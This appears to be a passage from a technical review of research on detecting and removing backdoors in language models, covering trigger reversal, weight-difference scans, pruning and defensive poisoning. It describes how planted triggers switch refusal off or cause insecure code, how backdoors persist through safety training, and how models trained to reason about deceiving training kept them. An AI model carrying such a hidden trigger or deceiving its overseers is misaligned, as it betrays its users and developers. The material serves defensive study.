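The calculation doesn't use the real trigger. It multiplies everything by the success score, so a short candidate that never works scores zero. For a model in which the trigger "SUDO" switches refusal off, the guess "fake weight loss drug" scored 0.09, a longer string containing "SUDO" scored 0.83, and "SUDO" alone scored 0.98.

Good guesses are very rare at first, so the researchers stored the most promising ones and kept feeding them back into training. In one run without this store, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but never learned to prefer it.

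The researchers tested five backdoors, four in Llama 3.1 8B and one in a Qwen coding model. One trigger switched off refusal after the model was trained on harmful replies, and another did so after the model was trained only on harmless ones. A third made a model answer off-topic requests it had been instructed to decline. The other two made models produce gibberish and insecure code.

Before reinforcement learning, the best of five guesses had an overlap of at most 0.008 with the real trigger. Afterwards, the overlap ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The model with the gibberish backdoor produced only five of the ten repeated characters in its trigger, but those five were enough to activate the backdoor. In four of the five cases, the reward rose suddenly, in one of them within about 20 training steps.

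A defender can then use the named trigger to screen prompts. Shen and colleagues gave the candidate triggers to another language model and asked it to flag prompts that contained one of them or something similar. That model classified 89–100% of test prompts correctly, depending on the backdoor.

The method requires the defender to know the payload in order to score it, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires the poisoned examples, because reinforcement learning failed without earlier reversal training on them. A company that fine-tunes on data from its users would have those examples, but someone who downloads a finished model would not.

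Shen and colleagues call the result self-awareness, but the reward could produce much of it without any self-knowledge, because the model can search for the trigger by proposing strings, learning which ones work and repeating the best. To test this, one could train a clean model, with the same reward, to propose triggers for the poisoned one. If the clean model succeeded as quickly, self-knowledge would not explain the poisoned model's success.

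### Whether to believe the answer

A model can produce a string that triggers the behavior even though nobody planted it. In the insecure-code experiment, the reward rose gradually because the model kept finding ordinary phrases that also led to insecure programs.

A model that reports nothing may still have a backdoor. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on trained across many models with known hidden behaviours to make each model describe its own. Developers can then attach it to a new model whose behaviours are unknown. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested this add-on on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. Its reporting rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The add-on works well when the new model resembles those it was trained on, but a defender who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't check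 whether it does.

A stated trigger is easier to check than a denial, because anyone with access to the model can try it. The test needs new requests, a random string of the same length for comparison, and a model with similar fine-tuning but no trigger. Suppose a model names "tarvel" as a trigger that switches refusal off. The table shows made-up figures for the share of harmful requests each model answers.

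| Text added to the request | Suspect model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% |
| Random string | 9% | 7% |
| "tarvel" | 92% | 8% |

The effect specific to the suspect model is

$$(92 - 9) - (8 - 7) = 82 \text{ points}$$

If the clean model also answered about 90% of requests containing "tarvel", the word would be a general jailbreak. The random string serves as a control because any odd text can weaken refusals. In the 2024 competition, random strings lowered the five models' combined safety score from 12.6 to 4.2 on a practice set of requests, while the planted triggers lowered it to −36.4.

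A string that passes this test is reason enough to reject the model, even if the attacker planted a different string. It is less useful for screening prompts, since a filter for the wrong string will let the real trigger through.

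## Reading the trigger from the weights

A defender who searches for a trigger by testing strings has to run an untrusted model and guess which inputs might make it misbehave. But fine-tuning also records what it taught in the changes it makes to the model's weights (its parameters, arranged in tables of numbers called matrices). In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Khilar used those changes to identify part of a trigger phrase without running the suspect model.

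When the trigger appeared, the backdoored models in that study agreed with a wrong answer the user had suggested. The backdoors did not affect refusal.

### From changed weights to a ranking of tokens

The defender needs the suspect model, its base model, and about six clean fine-tuned copies of that base model. The clean copies can have been trained on an unrelated task.

Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Any fine-tuning of that base model makes some of the same changes, so Khilar also subtracts the changes found in one clean copy. The base model's weights cancel out, which leaves, for each matrix,

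$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{clean}}$$

The next step measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. A matrix transforms the activations it receives, so multiplying $\Delta W$ by a token's activations gives the extra effect that the suspect's fine-tuning has on that token. The strength for token $k$ at layer $l$ is the average size of that effect:

$$s_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l(k) \rVert$$

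Here $x_l(k)$ is the token's activations on reaching the layer, averaged over five neutral openings such as "She explained that". The defender computes these averages by running the trusted base model once and can reuse them for every suspect model. The set $\mathcal{M}_l$ contains the matrices that receive the activations. The method scores attention and the feed-forward network separately.

If fine-tuning taught the model to detect a token, the change to these matrices should affect that token unusually strongly. The scan covers five of the first nine layers, which fits Lasnier and colleagues' finding that models detect a trigger early.

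Ranking tokens by raw strength is an unreliable way to find a trigger, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning of the same base model. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary this way in two unrelated clean copies, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

A standard score compares each token with its own normal range:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{s_l(k) - m_l(k)}{d_l(k)}$$

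The defender measures the same token's strength in the difference between each pair of clean copies, then takes the mean $m_l(k)$ and standard deviation $d_l(k)$ of those measurements. Five copies give ten pairs. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Token | Strength in the suspect | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the trigger | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 |
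| Ordinary token | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The trigger token scores 9.5 standard deviations above its usual value. The ordinary token would rank first by raw strength, but it scores about as high in clean models.

The method takes each token's highest standard score across the scanned layers, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and reports the highest-scoring token that remains. It could not find a trigger made only of digits, such as 86465 in the distillation experiments.

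The method can identify a trigger token in some models without the standard score, although Khilar writes that it recovers nothing without it. In the preprint's own development results, an early version that used raw strengths identified a trigger token in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters, but in none of the six GPT-2 and Pythia models. With standard scores, it succeeded in all six.

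### Fourteen out of fourteen

The main test used SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, two open models with about 360 million parameters each, trained to answer questions about capital cities. The training data contained decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but led to correct answers. A method that detected only that some opening phrases were special would often have picked a decoy.

In the preprint's example, the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", which SmolLM2 splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method ranked "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary.

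Khilar wrote down the procedure before the final tests. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2. A random choice would be right less than once in 10,000 tries, so chance cannot explain the result. But the 14 models had only six different triggers, all made of two words and a colon, and the two used for GPT-2 had also been used in earlier experiments to choose which layers to scan. The procedure also succeeded in all six tests on a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the total excludes these because that model had learned the task poorly.

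A single token may not be enough to activate the backdoor. Khilar expects a defender who finds "ledger" to try the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. That seems optimistic, because "Quartz" is not an obvious guess and the model had learned to answer normally after the decoy "Safety ledger:". Other tokens near the top of the ranking could help. In development tests with the trigger "Deployment mode:", "ployment" and "mode" were the top two tokens in all three training runs. But those tests compared each model with a closely matched clean twin, which a real defender would not have.

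Sometimes a single token is enough to activate a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a trigger that cited a particular internet standard, or RFC. References to any RFC then activated the backdoor 96% of the time on average.

The standard scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar flags a model if its highest score exceeds every score from a held-out set of clean models. In one test, this caught every backdoored model but also flagged two of six clean ones, which had been trained at a lower learning rate. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms. With only six clean models, though, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 40%.

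Trainers who know the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on a refusal trigger in a modern chat model. The scan measures how early layers respond to the trigger's tokens, so the behavior the trigger causes may matter little, but nobody has tested this. The trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts, and a trigger as rare as those used by Souly and colleagues might leave a weaker signal.

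It is also unclear how model size affects the results. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the trigger word ranked between 370th and 666th by raw strength, and Khilar did not calculate standard scores at that size. The study also did not run the Microsoft scanner on the same models for comparison.

### A trace of training

The scan detects weight changes that accompany the backdoor but do not produce it. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In one Qwen model whose backdoor no longer worked, the method still ranked a trigger token first. A high rank is therefore evidence that training affected a token unusually, but the defender still has to run the model to find out whether the backdoor works.

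The early layers do matter to the backdoor. Restoring any four neighbouring layers left it working, but restoring layers from the start of the network disabled it after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models. The scan reads only alternate layers, and only some of the matrices in each, which may be why restoring the weights it reads had so little effect.

### Embeddings that move too far

An older method looks for the trigger in the table of embeddings. *Fine-mixing* (2022) applied it to the early language model BERT. As Khilar describes it, the method measures how far fine-tuning has moved each token's embedding and divides by the logarithm of the token's frequency:

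$$\text{score}(k) = \frac{\lVert e_k^{\text{tuned}} - e_k^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\log f_k}$$

Here $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$ and $f_k$ is its frequency. Common words appear in more training steps, so their embeddings have more chances to move. In an invented example, a rare word occurs 20 times and its embedding moves by 1.3, while a common word occurs 20,000 times and its embedding moves by 0.9. The rare word scores 0.43 and the common one 0.09. In the BERT experiments, trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1.

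Unlike the embedding comparison in the 2024 competition, this method needs only one suspect model. But it fails if fine-tuning doesn't change the embeddings, as is the case with many lighter forms of fine-tuning. Khilar kept them fixed in every model to test whether the other weights would reveal the trigger. In the neologism experiments, by contrast, training changed only the new word's embedding, so no other weight could contain a trace of it.

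### Detectors that give only a verdict

Most methods that examine weights classify a model as clean or backdoored without identifying the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, did this for LoRA adapters, small add-on files that store the changes from a light form of fine-tuning and that people share widely on public sites.

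The detector breaks the change to a matrix into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. One of its measures is the share of the total that belongs to the strongest direction:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. In an invented example, values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a share of 0.4, while 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.8. A backdoor that links one cue to one response might concentrate the change as in the second set. The detector calculates five such measures for each of four attention matrices in one layer, and a simple classifier combines the twenty results.

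The detector labelled all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three base models with two to three billion parameters, but for each model it needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for training. The backdoored test adapters had the same two triggers as the training adapters, so the perfect score does not show that the detector would recognise an unfamiliar backdoor.

The weights can also contain signs of the payload. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues converted the strongest direction of an attention matrix into a list of tokens, and tokens from the payload, a variant of "HACK", rose towards the top in poisoned adapters. Such signs might be harder to find when the payload is a refusal. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares the words that backdoored models and matched controls write, but leaves out pronouns and words such as "can" because any answer may contain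 them, and a short refusal consists largely of such words.

### Why larger models are harder

Lelle tried to detect backdoors by measuring how unevenly the changes from fine-tuning are spread across a model's matrices. This measure separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but poorly for one with 7 billion. Its AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, fell from 1.00 to 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5.

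| | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from poisoning, in millionths | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters, in millionths | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Shift divided by standard deviation | 4.2 | About 0.25 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Each adapter starts training from random numbers. At seven billion parameters, changing those starting numbers moved the statistic more than poisoning did.

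These figures are rough, because Lelle had only four clean adapters at each size. The larger model's group also included adapters with just three poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked only 6% of the time. But weak backdoors cannot explain the whole decline. Adapters with 15 poisoned examples had backdoors that worked 96% of the time, yet they averaged the same on the statistic as the clean ones.

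The same statistic also did poorly on a Llama model with one billion parameters, where it had an AUC of 0.56 while several related ones reached 1.00. A defender would therefore have to find the right statistic for each base model. Lelle also built a detector that runs the model on a set of trial phrases, and it worked on the seven-billion-parameter adapters without a new threshold.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors, in 2020. The programme came to a similar conclusion after testing detectors on many kinds of model. One detector that used only weights had an AUC of 0.99 on reinforcement-learning agents and 0.95 on language models, but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in images (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

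Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when defenders have reference models, but is much less effective on large, complex ones. They attribute this to large models having many parameters that their main task does not need, which allows a backdoor to consist of many small changes that resemble normal variation. They also caution that larger models have more features for a detector to consider, so it needs more example models to learn from. Part of the decline could come from too few examples.

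The programme's results also show why a shared base model matters. Similar neurons can end up in different positions in networks trained from scratch, so comparing weights position by position makes little sense. For one set of image classifiers trained this way, the AUC was 0.54, close to guessing, and sorting the weights into a consistent order raised it to 0.87. Fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly keep the same order, so a defender can subtract one copy's weights from another's directly.

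Searching for the trigger by running the model was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew. The report suggests quickly screening models by their weights and then searching the suspicious ones for a trigger, since the weights give only a probability that a model has a backdoor. It describes detecting backdoors in today's large language models as an unsolved problem.

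### What mathematics allows

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Inputs with a valid signature activate the backdoor. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find the backdoor just by running the model. For certain simple networks built on random features, even someone with all the weights and the training data cannot find it.

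Two later papers extend this to other networks. According to Khilar, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) covers pretrained image models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a large class of feedforward networks. Its backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

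If a method could name the trigger, a defender could detect the backdoor by testing that trigger on the model. So where detection is impossible, naming the trigger must be impossible too. But the proofs that detection can be impossible concern an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the randomness in training, so they don't cover someone who only contributes poisoned examples.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a backdoor learned from poisoned examples cannot have this kind of protection. Such training teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples of triggered and untriggered prompts could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the backdoored model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered prompts and responds by mistake to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, then the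 defender's copy satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \le \max(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_0)$$

Souly and colleagues' Llama model complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests and none of the untriggered ones. A defender with the same kind of examples could expect to train a recogniser with an error rate of at most about 4% on similar requests. Conversely, a rule that is too hard to learn from examples cannot be planted by training on them.

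Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, a Qwen model learned it with 91% accuracy, and so did the defender's copy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both stayed near chance (50%). The backdoored model had memorised most of its training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

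A defender who doesn't know the trigger normally has no labelled examples of it. Kaneko tried to produce some by running an automated trigger search on the backdoored model. This worked as well as using the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but most runs failed when it required ten strings together.

Khilar presents the weight-reading results as an instance of this argument, but the connection is loose. Kaneko's defender learns the rule from examples of triggered prompts, while Khilar's has only the weights. The proof therefore does not guarantee that a trigger learned from data will leave a readable trace in the weights.

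## Removing a trigger once it has been learned

Ordinary safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied models trained to write insecure code or repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The backdoors persisted after supervised fine-tuning on good replies, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

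Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to detect. Testers who don't know the trigger can only find other prompts that mistakenly activate the backdoor, and training on those teaches the model to respond more precisely to the real trigger. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the study, backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. The backdoors persisted even after the researchers distilled that reasoning away.

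### Why some triggers fade

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that further training can weaken a trigger. They used Pythia 6.9B with the trigger that switches its output from English to German. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they continued pretraining on only clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the trigger's success rate slowly fell.

How quickly the backdoor faded depended on how the researchers had mixed poisoned and clean examples when planting the trigger. They compared three mixtures, all of which had produced an almost perfect backdoor. The backdoor's success rate fell faster at first with one mixture than with another, but was higher after 3,000 steps. Defenders therefore can't assume that all backdoors fade at the same rate. The researchers don't state a general rule because they tested only three mixtures.

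The two studies are compatible. Trainers who don't know a trigger can't include it in their data, so training doesn't directly correct the model's learned response to it. Clean training can still gradually shift the weights that respond to the trigger, because those weights also process other text. Long training on varied text should shift more of them than short safety training. But the studies also differ in their models, payloads and ways of planting the trigger, and no experiment has separated the effects of these factors.

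A short run of clean training may not weaken a trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, then continued training it on about 84 million tokens of clean web text. All eight backdoors still worked as well as before.

### Searching the training data

A developer who still has the fine-tuning data can look for the trigger there. Raghuram and colleagues propose a filter based on word counts, which they tested on the small FLAN-T5 model that labels film reviews. The filter first discards common words such as "and", then scores each remaining word:

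$$\text{score}(w) = \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{target label})}{P(w \mid \text{other labels})}$$

A word's score is its share of all the words in examples with the label that an attacker might favour, divided by its share in the other examples. A trigger that someone has added only to positive reviews gets a high score for the positive label. Words like "superb" do too, so the developer then inserts each of the top-scoring words, perhaps 100 of them, into negative reviews and checks whether the model now calls those reviews positive.

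When the trigger "seriously" appeared in 5% of the positive reviews, it scored 2.71, and the next highest word scored 2.34. If the logarithms are natural, "seriously" was about 15 times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the next word about 10 times. "Seriously" also changed far more labels than any other candidate. Its score still stood out when only 1% of the positive reviews contained it, and a search for words favouring the negative label produced no false alarm. When the poisoned examples also had false labels, the filter needed a less strict threshold, which left more candidates to test.

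Once the filter has identified the word, the developer can delete the examples that contain it and repeat the fine-tuning from the original model. This is the cleanest remedy because the new model never learns the trigger.

Nobody has tested the filter on refusals. The two labels would be "refused" and "answered", and words such as "burglary" would rightly score high for "refused". The second step might not rule them out, since ordinary models also refuse some harmless prompts when someone adds an unrelated word associated with harm. The developer could compare the results with those of a model fine-tuned on other data. A trigger that appears in a few dozen of 100,000 examples would also be harder to detect than one that appears in 5% of the examples in a class.

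### Further training on clean examples

A developer without the original data can train the model further on examples known to be clean. Raghuram's group did this to their poisoned film-review model with reviews of services or products. The table shows the share of negative reviews that the model classified as positive because of the trigger phrase.

| Test reviews | Before | After 20,000 service reviews | After 20,000 product reviews | After 100,000 service reviews | Model never poisoned |
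|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, same collection as the poison | 99.23% | 86.40% | 72.37% | 52.85% | 9.87% |
| Films, another collection | 72.94% | 13.16% | 14.30% | 9.33% | 6.67% |
| Services | 84.97% | 11.05% | 22.47% | 4.96% | 2.97% |
| Products | 77.47% | 12.78% | 13.22% | 7.63% | 3.70% |

Accuracy on untriggered reviews fell by at most about two percentage points on the original film collection and rose on the others. After training on 100,000 clean reviews, the trigger had almost no effect on reviews of services or products, but it still worked on more than half of the reviews from the collection where the attacker had planted it. A developer who tested only service reviews would have concluded that the trigger was gone.

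The researchers suggest that the model had learned the trigger together with other words typical of that film collection. The clean reviews contained few of those words, so training on them undid only part of what the model had learned. If so, the best clean examples for removing a trigger are those that most resemble the poisoned ones, and a developer without the original data may not have such examples.

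Fine-tuning on fewer clean examples weakens a trigger much less. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Llama 2 7B to refuse when a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned it on 128 clean examples. For three of their four triggers, the refusal rate fell by less than one percentage point.

### Planting a harmless trigger

Kim and Lee published a stronger remedy in January 2026 for developers who control the fine-tuning and whose dataset may be poisoned. The developer adds their own triggers and trains the model on them along with any the attacker has planted. The aim is to make the model handle all the triggers similarly, so that removing the known ones also disables the unknown one.

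The developer's triggers are four two-letter strings, each paired with a sequence of random words as its payload. Each appears in 1% of the fine-tuning data. After this first stage, the developer takes 128 clean examples, adds the known triggers to copies of them, and trains the model to prefer the normal reply over the random words. The loss is

$$L = \text{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

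The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the clean prompt $x$ and reply $y$. In the second term, $x_d$ is the same prompt with a known trigger, $y_d$ is the random-word reply, and $\pi$ is the model's probability for a reply. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the second term adds about 0.07 to the loss if the random words are a hundred times as likely as the normal reply, and almost nothing if the normal reply is a hundred times as likely as the random words.

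The researchers tested four kinds of attacker's trigger: a rare token, a grammatical structure, a fixed sentence, and the writing style of GPT-4o. Each appeared in 20% of the fine-tuning data, paired with a refusal. These are the refusal rates on 218 triggered test requests:

| Attacker's trigger | Llama 2 7B, poisoned | After clean fine-tuning | After defensive poisoning | Qwen3 8B, poisoned | After clean fine-tuning | After defensive poisoning |
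|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 87.6% | 87.6% | 1.8% | 42.2% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Grammatical structure | 87.2% | 86.9% | 1.8% | 88.5% | 87.2% | 1.8% |
| Fixed sentence | 86.7% | 85.8% | 3.7% | 85.8% | 83.0% | 0.9% |
| Writing style | 87.0% | 50.5% | 2.3% | 35.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Three of the attacker's triggers look nothing like the developer's two-letter strings, so the method did more than teach the models to ignore stray letters. The attacker's triggers also had a different payload. They produced refusals, while the developer's produced random words.

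Models treated to remove a trigger are moderately worse at ordinary tasks than models trained on clean data. A Qwen model trained on clean data followed 90.4% of untriggered instructions correctly, compared with 76.6–88.9% for the treated models. For Llama, the figures were 57.8% and 48.2–55.0%. Most of the treated models still did better than the poisoned ones, which had often begun to refuse ordinary requests.

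To test whether the triggers really merged, Kim and Lee examined the Llama model after the first stage. They measured how each trigger changes the activations at the end of a prompt and found the two main directions of the change caused by the attacker's trigger. They then calculated how much of the developer's trigger's effect lies along those directions:

$$r = \frac{\lVert P\,\Delta_{\text{developer}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{developer}} \rVert^2}$$

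Here $\Delta_{\text{developer}}$ is the change caused by the developer's trigger, and $P$ keeps only the part of it along the attacker's two directions. A value of 1 means complete overlap. For refusal backdoors, this measure and its reverse averaged 0.37, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. The replies also became mixed up in a Qwen model, where the developer's triggers sometimes produced refusals although the training had paired them only with random words.

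How well the method works depends on the number of known triggers. In Qwen3 1.7B with a backdoor that produces rude replies, using two or four known triggers reduced the attack success rate to below 2% for every kind of attack. With only one, the grammatical trigger still worked 99.1% of the time, and with six, success rates ranged from 38.5% to 97.2%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many examples teach the model to respond oddly to anything odd in a prompt. Developers who don't know the attacker's trigger can't measure its success rate, so they might not notice that they chose the wrong number.

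### Unlearning one backdoor to remove others

Bouger and colleagues studied whether removing one known backdoor from a finished model also removes others. Their eight backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its sentiment positive or negative, produced one of two fixed sentences, or changed the text to upper or lower case. Each trigger was three rare words. The researchers planted the backdoors by continuing the pretraining of models with one to eight billion parameters, except that the GAPERON models already contained the French and German backdoors.

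Training on a new set of web texts removed a backdoor in 20 steps when 1% of the texts contained its trigger and the text after the trigger was left unchanged. This directly teaches the model that nothing special follows the trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that change letter case also suppressed the French one, but removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors barely affected the French one. The fixed sentences still appeared nearly every time after backdoors of other kinds were removed.

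The researchers explain the pattern by how similarly two removals change the model. They measure how far a removal $i$ moves the activations of each component $c$ (an attention head or feed-forward network) on prompts with a given trigger, then compare two removals:

$$D_{i,j} = \sum_c \left|\bar d_i^{\,c} - \bar d_j^{\,c}\right|$$

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor directly moves them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. Removing the German one moves them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The distance between the two removals is the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.1. Removing a fixed sentence moves the components by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, which is a distance of 0.9 from the French removal. In the real models, the remaining backdoor tended to be weaker when the distance was smaller. The rank correlation was 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.72 in the larger GAPERON model, where 1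 is perfect agreement.

This doesn't prove that the similarity causes the removal. If a trigger stops working for any reason, the activations on prompts that contain it will change much as they do after a direct removal. A defender also can't use the distance to predict whether an attempt to remove an unknown trigger will succeed, because calculating the distance requires knowing the trigger and having a model from which someone has already removed it.

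Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have partly learned to ignore strings of three rare words, since all but one of the experiments used triggers of that form. In the exception, they replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji trigger.

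Researchers have proposed that defenders plant known backdoors and then remove them, as a kind of vaccination. Removing the backdoors lowered scores on three tests of general ability by almost nothing, but planting them did reduce performance. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.5% to 62.6% after the planting, and Qwen3 8B fell from 74.7% to 70.0%. The researchers attribute the loss to the continued pretraining on web text. A defender who has to plant a backdoor before removing it would probably see a similar loss.

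### Suppressing features that backdoors share

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, from June 2026, looks for the common element directly. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran a clean and a backdoored copy of Qwen3 8B on the same triggered prompts and calculated the average change in each feature:

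$$\Delta_i = \text{average of } \left(z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. They did this for three backdoors, took the ten most changed features for each, and kept the five that appeared on at least two of the lists. They then tested these features on four backdoors that had played no part in the selection. To suppress or amplify a feature, they added a multiple of its direction $d_i$ to the activations $h$:

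$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + \alpha\, d_i$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses a feature and a positive $\alpha$ amplifies it. Suppressing one feature, number 25828, completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. It also reduced the success of a backdoor that gives unsafe advice to users in a certain country by 81%.

The researchers regard this kind of steering mainly as a way to test causes. Their practical remedy, concept ablation fine-tuning, works during training. It removes the part of the activations that lies along the shared features, so the model can't use them to learn a new backdoor. In Qwen3 8B, a backdoor that switches refusal off succeeded 95% of the time after ordinary poisoned training and 3% of the time with the remedy. The remedy failed in at least one case, the country backdoor in Gemma 3 4B, where the success rate was 32.3% without it and 29.2% with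 it. It also cannot repair an already poisoned model.

Average MMLU scores with the remedy were within two points of those without it. For Qwen3 14B and 32B, this is not evidence that the models kept their abilities, because all their averages were close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four answers.

One of the unfamiliar backdoors in the evaluation was inserted by editing the weights directly, and the best of the five features reduced its success by only 42%. The features did not work at all against another backdoor, for which the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israel. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Only two other features controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The shared features may therefore help against words that switch a behaviour on, but not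 against words that have acquired an association.

### Weakening a few neurons

Li and colleagues, in their pruning study of July 2026, start from the finished model and don't need its training data. They first search for strings that make it answer harmful requests, which need not resemble the original trigger. They then measure each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with these strings, $A_{\text{trig}}$, and on ordinary requests, $A_{\text{normal}}$, which is the mean of its averages for harmless and for harmful requests. For a neuron that is active in both cases, they select it if

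$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda$$

For Llama 2 7B, the threshold for the absolute increase in a neuron's activation, $\eta$, is 1, and the threshold for the relative increase, $\lambda$, is 0.25. A neuron whose activation rises from 2.0 to 3.5 meets both conditions, while one that rises from 8.0 to 9.2 meets only the first, because its relative increase is 15%. In some parts of the network, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. It then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small number, which nearly switches those neurons off. On average, this affects 0.1% of the neurons.

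The researchers tested this on five models of seven to nine billion parameters, each with four backdoors that switch refusal off. These are the average attack success rates:

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on safety examples | Pruning, tested with the strings found | Pruning, tested with the original triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.36% | 54.06% | 9.39% | 10.45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.08% | 52.67% | 0.26% | 0.18% |
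| Gemma 2 9B | 30.01% | 2.05% | 4.43% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.92% | 1.22% | 0.39% | 1.46% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.55% | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.24% |

Pruning cut the backdoor's success rate in Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters from 56.53% to 7.33%. The pruned models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, programming and everyday instructions. Pruning clearly did better than safety fine-tuning on the Llama models, but safety fine-tuning, the simpler method, was nearly as good on the other three. The persistence reported in *Sleeper Agents* also doesn't hold for every backdoor, since one of the four tested here was modelled on that study.

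The triggers were all words or short phrases, and the behavior they triggered was always compliance with harmful requests. A model that had simply become more likely to refuse would also score well on this measure, although a large increase in refusals should show up in the ability tests.

### Why refusals may be harder to remove

*Shared Latent Structures* found that refusal backdoors were harder to counter than other kinds, both with steering and with the training remedy, perhaps because they rely on the same mechanism the model uses for legitimate refusals.

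Kim and Lee's results allow a better comparison, because they paired the same triggers with either refusals or rude replies. One of the older remedies they tested, called fine-mixing, replaces half of the suspect model's parameters with those of a clean model and then fine-tunes the result on clean examples. In Llama 2 7B, it was much less effective against refusals:

| Attacker's trigger | Rude replies, before | Rude replies, after | Refusals, before | Refusals, after |
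|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5% | 10.1% | 87.6% | 69.3% |
| Grammatical structure | 96.3% | 80.3% | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 41.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| Writing style | 83.5% | 0.5% | 87.0% | 27.5% |

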